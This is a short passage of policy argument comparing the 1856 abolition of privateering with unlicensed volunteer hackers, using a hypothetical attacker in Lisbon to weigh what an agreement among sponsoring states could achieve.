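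The 1856 precedent does not help with volunteers whom no state licensed. At that time, people who attacked ships without a licence were already pirates in law, and any navy could seize them on the high seas. Marta is in her flat in Lisbon, where only the Portuguese police can arrest her. She takes nothing that has to be sold through a court or a port, and she would attack the same bank whether or not a government approved. An agreement among sponsoring states could deprive volunteers like her of money, intelligence and better tools. It would also make an honest government's denial of involvement easier to believe, but only if it could expose governments that cheated.
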